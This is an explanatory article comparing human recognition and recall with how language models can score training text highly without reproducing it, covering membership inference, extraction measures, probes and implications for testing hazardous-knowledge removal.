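# Recognition without recall in language models and what it means for hazardous knowledge

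## What do recognition and recall mean, in people and in language models?

Recall means producing an answer from memory, while recognition means telling the answer from alternatives when it is shown. Someone asked for the capital of Australia may not be able to name it, but may pick Canberra at once from a list that also includes Sydney, Melbourne and Perth.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show a similar gap. After learning from a very large body of text, a model may give a passage from it a score that distinguishes the passage from new text, yet almost never write the passage out. This gap matters for privacy, copyright and hazardous knowledge, meaning information that could help someone cause mass harm, chiefly in biology, chemistry and computer security. Whether a model seems to have such knowledge depends partly on whether a tester asks it to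 choose an answer or to supply one. Psychologists met the same difficulty in people long before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

### Recognising what one cannot recall

Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, asked 32 students general-knowledge questions until each had missed 21. The students then took a four-option test on nine of the questions they had missed. They chose the right answer 49% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing. If students either recognised the answer or guessed evenly among the four options, they recognised about a third of the answers they had failed to recall. The true share may be lower, because a person can also find the right option by ruling out wrong ones. For example, someone asked to pick the capital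 of Australia might rule out Sydney and Melbourne without any memory of Canberra.

People have some sense of what they would recognise. In a 1965 experiment, the psychologist Hart asked people questions, had them predict which of the missed answers they would recognise, and then gave them a multiple-choice test. Psychologists call the sense behind these predictions a feeling of knowing. It usually predicts recognition better than chance, but far from perfectly. In the experiment with the 32 students, Nelson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.29 between the feeling and later success, where 0 means no relation and 1 means complete agreement.

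People who cannot recall a word sometimes still know part of it. In *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon* (1966), Brown and McNeill read out definitions of rare words and produced several hundred cases in which a person could not quite recall a familiar word. Before the word came, people knew some of its letters, how many syllables it had and where the stress fell. Brown (1991), in *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience*, estimated that this happens about once a week in everyday life, and that the word comes during the episode roughly half the time. Failing to recall something therefore does not show that the memory has gone. The person may only need a cue, meaning partial information such as a first letter.

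### Familiarity and recollection

Most laboratory experiments on recognition measure memory for a list rather than knowledge of facts. People study some words or pictures and later see them mixed with new ones. In an old/new test, they judge whether each item is old or new. In a forced-choice test, they see several items together and pick the one they studied. In recall tests, people have to produce the studied items themselves, without a hint in free recall and with one in cued recall.

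People can correctly identify more of the studied items on an old/new test without remembering them better. *Recognition Memory* (Yonelinas, Ramey and Riddell, 2022) illustrates this with two imaginary groups. One correctly calls 78% of the studied pictures old, and the other only 60%, but the first group also calls 35% of the new pictures old, against 10% for the second. The first group may simply be readier to answer "old". To separate memory from this readiness, researchers can measure correct and false identifications at many levels of strictness and compare the resulting curves. The same problem arises when someone sets a single cut-off on a language model's score and counts everything beyond it as remembered.

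Mandler (1980), in *Recognizing*, described seeing a man on a bus, being certain of having seen him before, and only later realizing that he is the butcher from the supermarket. Mandler attributed the initial certainty to familiarity, a graded signal that something has been encountered before. Identifying the man required a separate retrieval process. Later writers usually call the recovery of such details recollection.

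Mandler also drew on a 1969 experiment in which he and two colleagues had people sort unrelated words into categories of their own choosing. People who used more categories later recalled more words. The number of categories was only weakly related to how well they recognised words on the same day, but much more strongly related to it two and five weeks later. Mandler's explanation was that familiarity fades faster than the organisation people had given the list. Once a word no longer felt familiar, he argued, they had to check whether they could retrieve it as a member of the list, and the categories helped them retrieve it.

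A lot of later evidence supports a distinction between recollection and familiarity. *The Nature of Recollection and Familiarity* (Yonelinas, 2002), a review of thirty years of research, found that divided attention, time pressure and ageing harm recollection more than familiarity, while forgetting over short intervals affects familiarity more. *Recollection and Familiarity* (Yonelinas, Aly and colleagues, 2010) reports that people with amnesia have severe difficulty recollecting the details of past events, but often remain remarkably good at using familiarity to tell old items from new ones. It also proposes a formal difference between the two processes. Every item, old or new, is familiar to some degree, and studied items are more familiar on average. Recollection has a threshold, below which it provides no information that helps tell old items from new ones.

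Not everyone accepts that recollection and familiarity are separate processes. Some researchers argue that memories differ only in strength, and that "recollection" is just the name for a strong memory. This view is simpler and fits some of the results on single items, but it has trouble explaining why some manipulations change recollection without changing familiarity, or the reverse. Both sides agree that a person can correctly judge that they have encountered something before without being able to recall any detail of the encounter, and for language models this observation matters more than the dispute.

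In this literature, familiarity has a narrow meaning. Yonelinas and colleagues use it for the sense of having met a particular dog before, not for knowing that the animal is a dog. Knowing that Canberra is the capital of Australia is like knowing what a dog is, and differs from knowing that the word "Canberra" was on a list an hour ago. The same distinction applies to language models.

### Recalling what one cannot recognise

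People sometimes fail to recognise words they can recall, so recognition is not just recall with a lower threshold. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving (1968) had sixteen students learn 48 word pairs, such as TOOTH-ACHE and AIR-PORT, until they could supply the second word of every pair without error on two consecutive rounds. The students then received a sheet of 96 words and, with no time limit, ticked the second words they had learned. On average they missed 4.6 of the 48 and wrongly ticked fewer than one word, so guessing or a liberal standard cannot explain much of the result.

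Tulving and Thomson produced a far larger effect in 1973, in an experiment that *Encoding specificity revisited* (Hannon and Craik, 2001) describes. People first studied weakly related pairs such as whisky-WATER and were told to learn the word in capitals. They then saw a new cue, such as "lake", and wrote down six words that it brought to mind, often including "water". Next they circled any of those words that they remembered studying in capitals. They circled only 24% of the studied words they had written. Finally they saw the original cues again, such as "whisky", and recalled 63%.

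Tulving and Thomson explain this by the principle of encoding specificity, which says that a cue works only if the information in it became part of the memory when the memory formed. On this account, people stored water as something to drink with whisky, not as something to swim in. Hannon and Craik tested the idea with a similar design. Recognition was fairly high, at 46% and 53%, when the cues at study and at test had the same kind of relation to the word. It fell to 32% in one mismatched condition, as the principle predicts, but stayed at 46% in the other. They suggested that how richly a person had thought about the word at study might also matter. Mandler proposed instead that recognising the second word of a pair involves retrieving the pair from that word, which can fail even when people can retrieve the second word from the first.

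Some of what experimenters score as recall may not be remembering in the full sense. In *Recallable but not recognizable*, Ozubko, Sirianni and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether each word had been on a study list immediately after producing it. When a strong cue had prompted a word that was on the list, people called it new 22% of the time, compared with 7% when there was no cue. Recordings of brain activity led the researchers to suspect priming, in which having seen a word recently makes it come to mind more easily, with no memory of having studied it.

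The effect also occurs without a study list. Muter (1978) tested people on surnames that were already famous, and they failed to recognise 53.4% of the names they later recalled from a cue. For example, a person may not recognise "Cooper" in a list of surnames but still recall it when asked who wrote *The Last of the Mohicans*.

Tulving's original conclusion, that recall can beat recognition only when the cues differ, still seems right. A score on either test therefore reflects the cues as well as the memory. Recognition is usually the more sensitive test, but a failure to recognise something does not prove that the memory is absent.

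### How a language model scores and writes text

A language model works on tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It may pick the most probable token each time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities.

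Scoring a text uses the same computation as generating one, except that no tokens are picked. An experimenter gives the model a finished text and records the probability the model assigned to each token, given the tokens before it. Experimenters usually summarize these probabilities as the loss, which is lower when the probabilities are higher.

A model's scores can clearly show that it trained on a passage even if it would almost never write that passage. Suppose a model that trained on a 20-token passage gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, while a model that never saw it gives each a probability of 0.1. Sampling at random, the first model would write the whole passage about once in a million attempts, yet the probability it gives the passage is roughly a hundred trillion times higher than the second model's. Scoring also keeps errors from building up, because the experimenter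 supplies the true text before each token. When the model writes, it continues from its own output, so one early wrong token can lead the rest astray, even under greedy decoding.

A language model stores everything it retains from training in its weights, the numbers that training sets. It can also use information in its prompt, the text someone gives it, much as a student uses an open book. Experiments on "memory" in language models have tested the use of both sources, which are easy to confuse.

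Chauvet (2024), in *Memory GAPS*, adapted one of Tulving's tests for a small, older model by putting a list of 48 words in the prompt. When the list and the question were in the same prompt, the model identified every listed word it was asked about and never accepted an unlisted one. People in Tulving's original experiment identified 78% of the listed words. When the list was in an earlier message of the conversation, the model accepted 46% of the listed words and between 41% and 50% of the unlisted ones, depending on their kind, which amounts to guessing. These results measure how well a model reads text it is given, so they are not evidence about what training left in its weights.

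Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, tested memory stored in the models' weights. He trained existing models on 600 sentences that were new to them, then tested them with no copy to consult. To test recognition, he compared each studied sentence with an unseen one and counted the trial correct if the studied sentence had the lower loss. To test recall, he gave the model the first half of a studied sentence and let it complete the rest. After one exposure, almost all the models recognised the sentences very accurately, but their recall was far from perfect. Most needed three exposures to complete ordinary sentences almost perfectly.

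### A passage, a fact or an encounter

"The model remembers it" can mean at least three things. The model may have stored a passage word for word, as a person memorises a poem. It may have stored a fact, such as which city is the capital of Australia, without tying it to any particular sentence. Or its behaviour may show that a certain document was in its training data, which is closest to finding the butcher on the bus familiar before working out who he is. Membership inference is the attempt to establish whether a document was in the training data.

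None of these guarantees the others. Because a fact may appear in thousands of documents, a model can state it without reproducing any of them. A model can also reproduce a false sentence word for word. A document may leave a detectable trace in the scores even when nobody can get the model to quote it or answer questions about its contents. Copyright disputes tend to concern passages, and privacy disputes may concern any of the three. Claims about misuse mostly concern facts and the ability to use them, since a person who wants help with a task has little need for exact wording.

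Developers have two main ways of keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model. Data filtering removes the material before training, so the model never learns it. Unlearning changes a model that has already trained on the material, to make it behave as if it never had. A test of unlearning has to specify which behaviour it measures, because a model that no longer explains something when asked may still give the correct explanation a better score than a false one.

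### Where the comparison with people breaks down

In a human recognition test, the person judges whether they have seen a word before, by answering "old" or circling it, and they can be wrong about their own memory. In Orhan's recognition test, the model makes no such judgement. It produces probabilities, as it does for any text, and the experimenter compares two losses and records the result as recognition. Orhan calls the loss a proxy for familiarity. The test does not show that the model could report having seen the sentence, or that a user could find out by asking it questions in a chat. Chauvet did ask the model for its own answer, but only about words in its prompt.

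Low loss is also a loose proxy for recognition, because it may mean that a model was trained on a text or only that the text is easy to predict. Before Orhan's training began, the models already tended to give ordinary English sentences a higher probability than strings of random words, even though they had not been trained on those particular sentences. The human studies handle a related problem by mixing old items with comparable new ones, and studies of models need similar comparisons.

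Feelings of knowing and tip-of-the-tongue states carry over least well to language models. In *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, Cleary and Schwartz (2025) define a tip-of-the-tongue state as the subjective feeling that one can or will remember something. A model's loss does not measure any feeling. A model can complete an answer from its first few letters, as a person can, but this similarity in behaviour gives no reason to think that the model's weights contain separate systems for familiarity and recollection, or that anything in the model corresponds to the experience of almost having the word.

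## Which measurements detect recognition, and which detect recall?

Nearly every test of memory in a language model starts from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of a text. Tests of recognition compare these probabilities with others, such as those of a false statement or those from another model. Tests of recall depend on whether the probabilities are high enough for the model to generate the text.

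### Loss, and choices between texts

Suppose a text has m tokens and the model gives them the probabilities q₁, q₂, …, qₘ, each computed from the true tokens before it. With ln for the natural logarithm,

loss = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln qₘ) / m

The loss on a text is 0 if the model gives every token a probability of 1. The simplest membership test counts every text with a loss below a cut-off as part of the training data, so it also counts unseen text that is easy to predict.

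In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed how badly a cut-off can fail. They trained a program to classify pictures, using 25,000 pictures and holding back another 25,000. The cut-off sorted 60% of the 50,000 pictures correctly. But among the 1% with the lowest loss, where the test should have been most reliable, only 48% came from the training data, so a very low loss was no evidence that the program had trained on a picture. None of the 1% with the highest loss came from the training data, so a high loss was good evidence that it had not.

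A two-way choice avoids the single cut-off. The tester scores a true or studied text and an alternative, and counts the trial as correct if

loss(true text) < loss(alternative)

Orhan's recognition test compared a model's loss on the true text with its loss on an alternative, so guessing would score 50%. The result depends heavily on the alternative, because a clumsy or unusual one will have a higher loss whether or not the model remembers the true text. If the two texts differ in length, the result can also depend on whether the tester compares average or total loss.

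Exposure extends the choice to many alternatives. The tester puts the true value, say a phone number, among decoys of the same type and ranks them all by loss:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true value)

*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured exposure by ranking the true value against up to 63 decoys. With all 63, a true value ranked first scored 6 bits and one ranked last scored 0. With a single decoy, the test is a two-way choice.

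### Comparison with models that never saw the text

A reference model shows how expected a text would be anyway. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues introduced, uses many of them. The tester trains models on random samples of similar data, so that half of the models train on the text in question and half do not. Each model then scores the text. The tester fits one normal curve to the scores from models that trained on it and another to the scores from models that did not, and finally looks up the score s from the model under test on both curves:

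Λ = p_in(s) / p_out(s)

Here p_in(s) is the height of the curve for models that trained on the text, and p_out(s) is the height for the others. A ratio of 20 means the score is 20 times as likely to come from a model that trained on the text as from one that did not, if both kinds of model are equally common. Each text has its own pair of curves, so an easy text no longer looks like a remembered one.

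The original attack used a transformed confidence score suited to classifiers. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that plain loss worked better for language models. The method takes a lot of compute. They trained more than 4,000 models from scratch, the largest with a billion weights, and used 128 reference models in most of their attacks. Going from 128 to 256 hardly improved the results. Testers without the compute to train many reference models often use a single one and subtract its log-probability from that of the model under test, which gives a noisier score.

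According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), LiRA is widely regarded as the best membership inference attack when false alarms must be very rare. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, dispute that it outperforms a rival method on language models. They also object, more basically, that a single score for a whole text hides which words the model has memorized. In their experiments on documents that contained personal details, the two highest-scoring texts scored high mainly because of words that were not private.

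### How well a membership test works

AUC summarises a test's performance over a whole set of texts:

AUC = P(a random member scores higher than a random non-member) + ½ P(they tie)

The AUC equals the accuracy of a two-way choice between a random text from the training data and a random text from outside it. An AUC of 0.7 means that the training text scores higher in 70% of such pairs, counting ties as half.

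AUC is a poor measure of whether a test can identify any particular text with confidence. Carlini, Chien and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the second is right about each person 50.05% of the time. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first could expose anyone. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members that pass a cut-off so strict that only, say, 0.1% of non-members pass it.

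In experiments on Wikipedia sentences, LiRA classified 65.6% correctly, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified only 1.4% of the training-set members. At that rate, about 93% of the sentences it flagged would be members if members and non-members were equally common, but only about 12% would be if non-members outnumbered members by a hundred to one.

Both measures also need members and non-members to be the same kind of text. Some studies used texts published after a model's training as non-members and reported AUCs of about 0.8. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues note that such a test may only distinguish newer writing from older writing, and that many attacks barely beat guessing in controlled comparisons.

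### Getting the text out

Most researchers test recall by giving a model the opening of a training text and checking whether it writes the rest. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string s extractable with k tokens of context if s follows some k-token string p in the training data and the model produces s from p by greedy decoding. The true token must therefore have the highest probability at every position of s. They required an exact match of 50 tokens.

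A model that fails to complete a passage from its training data may only have needed a longer prompt. In one study, a model completed 33% of the sampled training sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. (The sample deliberately over-represented repeated text, so these rates don't apply to the whole training set.) A correct completion can also mislead, because a model can complete some sequences without having trained on that dataset. GPT-2, an older model trained on a different dataset, completed about 6% of the sequences, mostly runs of numbers, repeated tokens and stock phrases. A model of similar size trained on the dataset completed 40%.

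Greedy decoding allows one attempt with one possible outcome, whereas users of a chatbot can ask repeatedly and get different answers. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore introduced (n, p)-discoverable extraction, which asks whether n attempts produce the text at least once with probability p or more. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, then

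q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ

All n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the tester needs 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ to be at least p. The number of attempts is therefore

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

rounded up to a whole number. Nobody has to make the attempts, because a single scoring pass over the text gives q. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, and the observed and predicted rates matched. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that do not write strictly from left to right, by multiplying the probability of each token at the step where the model fills it in.

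One of their examples shows that greedy decoding can miss text that sampling recovers. With greedy decoding, the model matched the first 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation, but it ranked the next true token second, so it chose the wrong token and did not return to the true text. Random sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step reproduced the whole continuation with a probability of 16.2%. By the formula, 14 attempts would give a 90% chance of reproducing it at least once.

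Greedy decoding can also overstate what users will see. It extracted 1.3% of a set of emails from a mid-sized model, but a user sampling randomly would have needed more than 17 attempts per email to match that rate with even odds for each email. With unlimited attempts, random sampling could reach 9.04%.

A model may produce a text it has never seen if n is large enough. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues tested this on emails from outside the training data and, with p set at 0.1, found practically no successes below 50,000 attempts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, instead use a fixed threshold and count a 50-token passage as extracted only if q is at least 0.1%. This requires a geometric mean probability of about 87% per token.

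### A 50-token example

Suppose a model trains on a 50-token passage from a cookery book, and this raises the probability of each token from 0.5 to 0.6. The loss per token falls from 0.69 to 0.51, and the passage becomes (0.6 / 0.5)⁵⁰, or about 9,100, times more likely. But the chance that a single random sample reproduces the passage is still 0.6⁵⁰, or about 8 in a trillion, so a 90% chance of success would take about 285 billion samples.

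These odds apply to random sampling. If every token had a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding would reproduce the passage on the first try, since no competing token could have a probability above 0.4. In real texts, some tokens are nearly certain and others are improbable. The odds above stay the same if 0.5 and 0.6 are geometric averages of the token probabilities, but greedy decoding then fails to reproduce the passage if another token ranks first at even one position.

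A ratio of 9,100 does not prove that the model trained on the passage. Training on other material also changes the probabilities of texts the model has never seen, so the ratio is useful only if it exceeds this normal variation. On a natural logarithmic scale, the passage gained 9.1. Suppose the gains of unseen texts of the same length follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. Only about one unseen text in 800 would gain as much as the passage. If gains for texts from the training data average 9.1 with the same spread, comparing the two curves, as LiRA does, favours training by about 100 to 1. If both standard deviations were 10, nearly one unseen text in five would gain as much, and the comparison would favour training by only 1.5 to 1.

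### Multiple choice and probes

For facts, the usual recognition test is multiple choice. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model picks the right option. With C options, guessing alone gives 1/C, and a simple correction estimates the share of answers the model actually recognised:

share recognised = (accuracy − 1/C) / (1 − 1/C)

The same correction turned the students' 49% into about a third. The correction overstates recognition when the wording gives the answer away or some options are easy to rule out. These limits apply equally to the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test knowledge used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

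On a multiple-choice question, the tester can let the model name a letter or compare its losses on the written-out options, and the two methods can give different results. The scoring also encourages guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten influential benchmarks, some of them multiple-choice, and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know".

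A probe ignores what the model writes. The tester records the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and trains a small classifier on them. In a common form, with h for the list of activations and w and b for the numbers the probe learns,

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

A probe that works on new examples shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the model uses it when answering, so the probe's success is not evidence of recognition or recall in the model's behaviour. The probe may also have learned to detect something that only correlates with truth in its training examples, such as the length or topic of a statement. Testers guard against this by trying the probe on unfamiliar topics and by checking that a second probe, trained on shuffled labels, fails.

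Which measure a tester can use depends on their access to the model. Someone with only a chat window can ask questions and try prompts, but cannot compute a loss unless the service gives the probabilities of tokens the tester supplies.

| Measure | What it detects | Access needed | Typical false reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | How expected a text is | Token probabilities | Taking predictable text for remembered text |
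| Two-way choice by lower loss | Recognition of a true or studied text against one alternative | Token probabilities | Crediting memory when the alternative is merely clumsy or rare |
| LiRA | Whether a text's score is typical of models that trained on it | Token probabilities, similar data and the means to train many models | Reading a high score as a sign that the model can write the text, or that it remembers the sensitive words |
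| AUC | How well a score separates members from non-members on average | Scores for texts of known membership | Assuming that the test is reliable for any single text, or using non-members of a different date or kind |
| True positives at a fixed low false-positive rate | How many members a test can identify with few false alarms | Scores for texts of known membership, with many non-members | Ignoring how rare members are among the texts tested |
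| Greedy extraction from a training prefix | Cued recall in a single attempt | Ability to prompt the model, control over decoding and the training text | Taking a failure as proof that nothing is stored, or a predictable continuation as memory |
| (n, p)-discoverable extraction | Cued recall over repeated attempts | Token probabilities, or many samples, and the training text | Counting chance successes when n is enormous |
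| Multiple choice | Recognition of a fact among options | The model's answers, or token probabilities | Taking guessing or elimination for knowledge, or a correct choice for an ability to explain |
| Probe | Information in the activations | The model's internals and labelled examples | Assuming that the model uses or can state whatever the probe can read |

### One family of comparisons

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue that most definitions of memorisation, and most attacks that look for it, belong to one family. Each compares the probability the model gives to the actual tokens with the probability some reference would give them. In its general form, the score is the average over the chosen tokens of

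ln(model's probability) − ln(reference's probability)

Measures differ in the reference they compare a text's score against. Plain loss uses a fixed number that is the same for every text. Exposure uses a set of decoys, and other methods use slightly altered copies of the text or the size to which an ordinary compression program shrinks it. Counterfactual memorisation, the cleanest definition, compares models that trained on the text with models that did not. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues approximate it with two models, each trained on one half of the data. The comparison cancels out what both models learned and leaves what is particular to the half that contains the text.

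Adding a decision rule to a definition of memorisation turns it into an attack. Membership inference applies a cut-off to a text's score, and exposure ranks candidate texts by their scores. Extraction searches by generating text from the model and checking the output. Conversely, an attack's score for a text can be used to measure how far the model has memorised it.

The argument holds up well for measures that use token probabilities, and it explains why one paper can use a score as a privacy attack while another uses the same score to define memory. It does not cover probes, which read activations. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also warn that the measures are not interchangeable, even though they share a core. For example, the cookery passage is 9,100 times likelier than a reference would make it, and a membership test depends on that ratio. But the passage's own probability is only 8 in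 a trillion, so random sampling is very unlikely to produce it.

### Why extraction implies membership but not the reverse

If a model readily reproduces a long and distinctive text, that text was almost certainly in its training data. Cooper and colleagues tested this with books that the models could not have seen. For one novel published after training, the models reproduced the copyright notice and popular quotations, but no other 50-token continuation had a probability of even one in a quadrillion. The threshold for extraction is a trillion times higher, so a distinctive text that passes it is far more probable than it would be for a model that had never seen it.

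A model can recognize a text without being able to recall it, as the cookery passage shows. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) accordingly treats membership inference as the most general form of leakage and extraction as a stronger attack. In practice, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues correctly identified many training texts that they had no realistic chance of extracting.

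Extracting a text shows that the model was trained on that text, but not which document it came from. Cooper and colleagues tested a model whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, and it still completed a few passages from one such book. These were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible, that very probably appeared elsewhere in the training data. Because the same text can appear in many documents, a membership test can also miss a text that is easy to extract. If copies are spread throughout the data, the reference models will have trained on some of them and will predict the text just as well.

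### Judging answers and generating them

Kalai and colleagues prove a link between recognising valid statements and producing them. They divide all plausible responses into valid ones and errors, and set an "Is-It-Valid" test made up half of valid responses from the training distribution and half of errors drawn evenly at random. The model does not state a verdict. The tester counts a response as judged valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. With V for the number of valid responses,

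rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudged responses) − V/E − δ

The term δ measures calibration at that cut-off. It is the difference between how often the model's output falls above the cut-off and how often text from the training distribution does.

The proof adds up two kinds of misjudgment, errors judged valid and valid responses judged to be errors. Each error judged valid has a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of errors, so if a tenth of all errors are misjudged, the model must generate errors at least a tenth of the time. If many valid responses fall below the cut-off, a well-calibrated model must also generate many responses from below it. Only V responses are valid, and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/E, so together they make up at most V/E of the model's output, and the rest of what it generates from below the cut-off must be errors.

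For questions about people's birthdays, E is 364 and V is 2, since both the right date and "I don't know" count as valid. Across a set of questions, the bound uses the largest V and the smallest E. If a model misjudges 10% of the test and δ is 1%, at least 18% of its answers are errors. Kalai and colleagues also show that when facts follow no pattern, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. *Innovation* (2026) distinguishes two conclusions of an earlier version of this result: that a calibrated model must make some errors, and that its error rate roughly equals the probability of the facts missing from its training data.

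The bound assumes that the training data contain no errors, although Kalai and colleagues expect errors in real data to increase the model's error rate. The bound is also informative only if plausible errors far outnumber valid responses and δ is small. They argue that δ should be small for base models, which have learned only to predict text, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the loss. Further training to turn a base model into an assistant can increase δ, and published results for GPT-4 show worse calibration after such training.

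For recognition without recall, the most important point is that the inequality sets only a minimum error rate. A model that judges validity poorly must make errors, but one that judges it well may still answer incorrectly. If a model misjudges nothing, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the bound allows any error rate. The bound also covers only false answers, not missing ones. A model that gives the right birthday a high enough probability to pass the Is-It-Valid test, but usually replies "I don't know", makes no error by this definition, even though it has failed to recall the date.

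## Can a model recognise a text it cannot reproduce?

Experiments that control exactly what a model is trained on show the gap between recognising a text and reproducing it most clearly. In ordinary training, a document may appear once among billions of other tokens, which often changes the model too little for it even to recognise the text.

### A few hundred sentences

Orhan based his recognition test on a 1967 experiment by the psychologist Shepard on how well people recognise sentences. Orhan tested 19 models, with between 125 million and 13 billion weights, and took his 600 study sentences from blog posts too recent for any of the models to have read. The alternative to a studied sentence was an unrelated sentence from the same blogs, a paraphrase or, in the most demanding version, the same sentence with one word replaced by a synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation".

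A model that had kept only the gist of a sentence would struggle to tell it from a paraphrase or a version with synonyms swapped in. Almost all the models had very high accuracy on both tests after one exposure to the sentence, and all were close to perfect after two. When the alternatives were unrelated sentences, every model was more accurate than the people in Shepard's experiment, although Shepard's sentences were shorter and simpler.

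Recall took more exposures, especially for text without structure. After two exposures, the best models completed most of the ordinary sentences but were near chance on sequences of random words, which they needed a third exposure to recall well. Orhan also found that the sentences one model recalled perfectly after a single exposure tended to be shorter than the rest, but were no easier for the model to predict beforehand.

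The gap between recognition and recall widened when Orhan went on training one of the models, GPT-J, on sentences from news articles. Its recall of random words fell to chance within about ten updates. Its recall of ordinary sentences also dropped steeply at first, but then declined slowly and was still above chance after 100,000 updates. GPT-J could still recognise the random sequences it could no longer complete, since it gave them a lower loss than random sequences it had not been trained on.

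Recognition of random sequences declined more when the alternative was an ordinary sentence, because training on the news articles had made ordinary English more probable in general. Earlier in the study, a single exposure to random sequences had the opposite effect, leading models to prefer them to ordinary sentences, partly because the loss on ordinary sentences rose. Comparisons between different kinds of text therefore reflect a model's recent training as well as its memory of particular items, a problem that also affects tests on real training data.

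Orhan's conditions were also unusually good for memory. He searched for the training settings that produced the best scores, and the models studied only 600 sentences before the first test. He repeated the experiments with a model that had trained on only 143 million tokens, and the results were similar. But in an ordinary training run, a model learns from each document alongside millions of others.

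### Models trained from scratch

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues looked for the same gap in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from scratch on a large body of text. They trained one of their models, which had 140 million weights, on about seven million web texts, using each text once. They used LiRA to score a pool of texts, half of which had been in the model's training data. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored as most likely to be training data, 713 were. A random 1,000 would have included about 500.

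The model was very unlikely to reproduce any of the 713 texts. Hayes and colleagues gave it the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 50. Even the most extractable text would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. They report a negative log-probability of about 5 for that text, which must be a base-10 logarithm, because a probability of 10⁻⁵ gives 230,000 attempts, while e⁻⁵ would give only about 340.

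Membership scores showed no correlation with ease of extraction, but the plot covered only the texts with the highest scores, and a correlation is harder to see in such a narrow range. The figure of 230,000 also comes from a very small model, and larger models reproduce more of their training data. Still, the result shows that a model can contain usable evidence that a text was in its training data, even when it has no realistic chance of reproducing that text.

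Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a sharper contrast in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained small models on carefully deduplicated sets of 64-token web passages. They tested membership with a simple cut-off on the loss, and tested recall by giving a model the first 32 tokens and letting it complete the passage by greedy decoding. In some cases the F1 score for membership reached 0.97 while the model completed none of the passages. F1 combines the share of members found with the share of flagged passages that are members, and they put guessing at 0.5.

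Morris and colleagues add that membership inference scored higher than extraction in every case. Part of that difference comes from the scales, since guessing scores 0.5 on membership inference and almost 0 on extraction. A membership inference score of 0.97 with no extraction is much harder to explain by the scales. But that result came from models trained on little data for their size, which have far more opportunity to memorise each passage than a commercial model has.

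Models in their experiments sometimes completed a passage exactly without having memorised it. When the training set was large enough, the models completed passages from it about as often as passages they had never seen. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, call such a completion reconstruction when the text follows a simple pattern.

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) found in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* that recognition does very little to make up for poor recall. They had a model write many possible continuations of passages that occurred only once in its training data, then used membership tests to pick out the familiar one. Most membership scores chose the true continuation about as often as the model's plain probabilities did, and some did worse. Such tests also cannot recover a text that the model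 never writes.

### How faint recognition can be

Hayes and colleagues found modest recognition under ordinary training conditions, even with 128 reference models. They trained models of several sizes, each for one pass through an amount of text suited to its size, at 20 tokens per weight. A model with 85 million weights had the highest AUC, 0.699, while the largest, with a billion weights, reached only 0.553. Recognition improved when a model with 44 million weights was trained twice on half as many texts, which raised its AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Another model reached 0.797 after ten passes through its data.

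The chance of correctly identifying an individual training text was often close to one half, and whether it was identified could change with the order in which the model had read its data. An AUC of 0.69 therefore does not mean that the model reliably recognises a particular 69% of its training texts.

Morris and colleagues explain weak recognition by comparing the training set's size with the model's capacity. They estimate that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits of information per weight. While the data fit within that capacity, a model can memorise individual passages. Once the data exceed it, the model has to rely more on patterns that many passages share, and its loss on training text becomes harder to distinguish from its loss on new text.

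They fitted a curve to this decline and used it to predict results for larger models. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, they chose three sizes of training set for which the curve predicted scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55. The observed scores were 0.96, 0.71 and 0.55. The set with the lowest score had about 171 million passages, or roughly seven tokens per weight. Current models train on a hundred or more tokens per weight, where the curve predicts a score of 0.5, the same as guessing.

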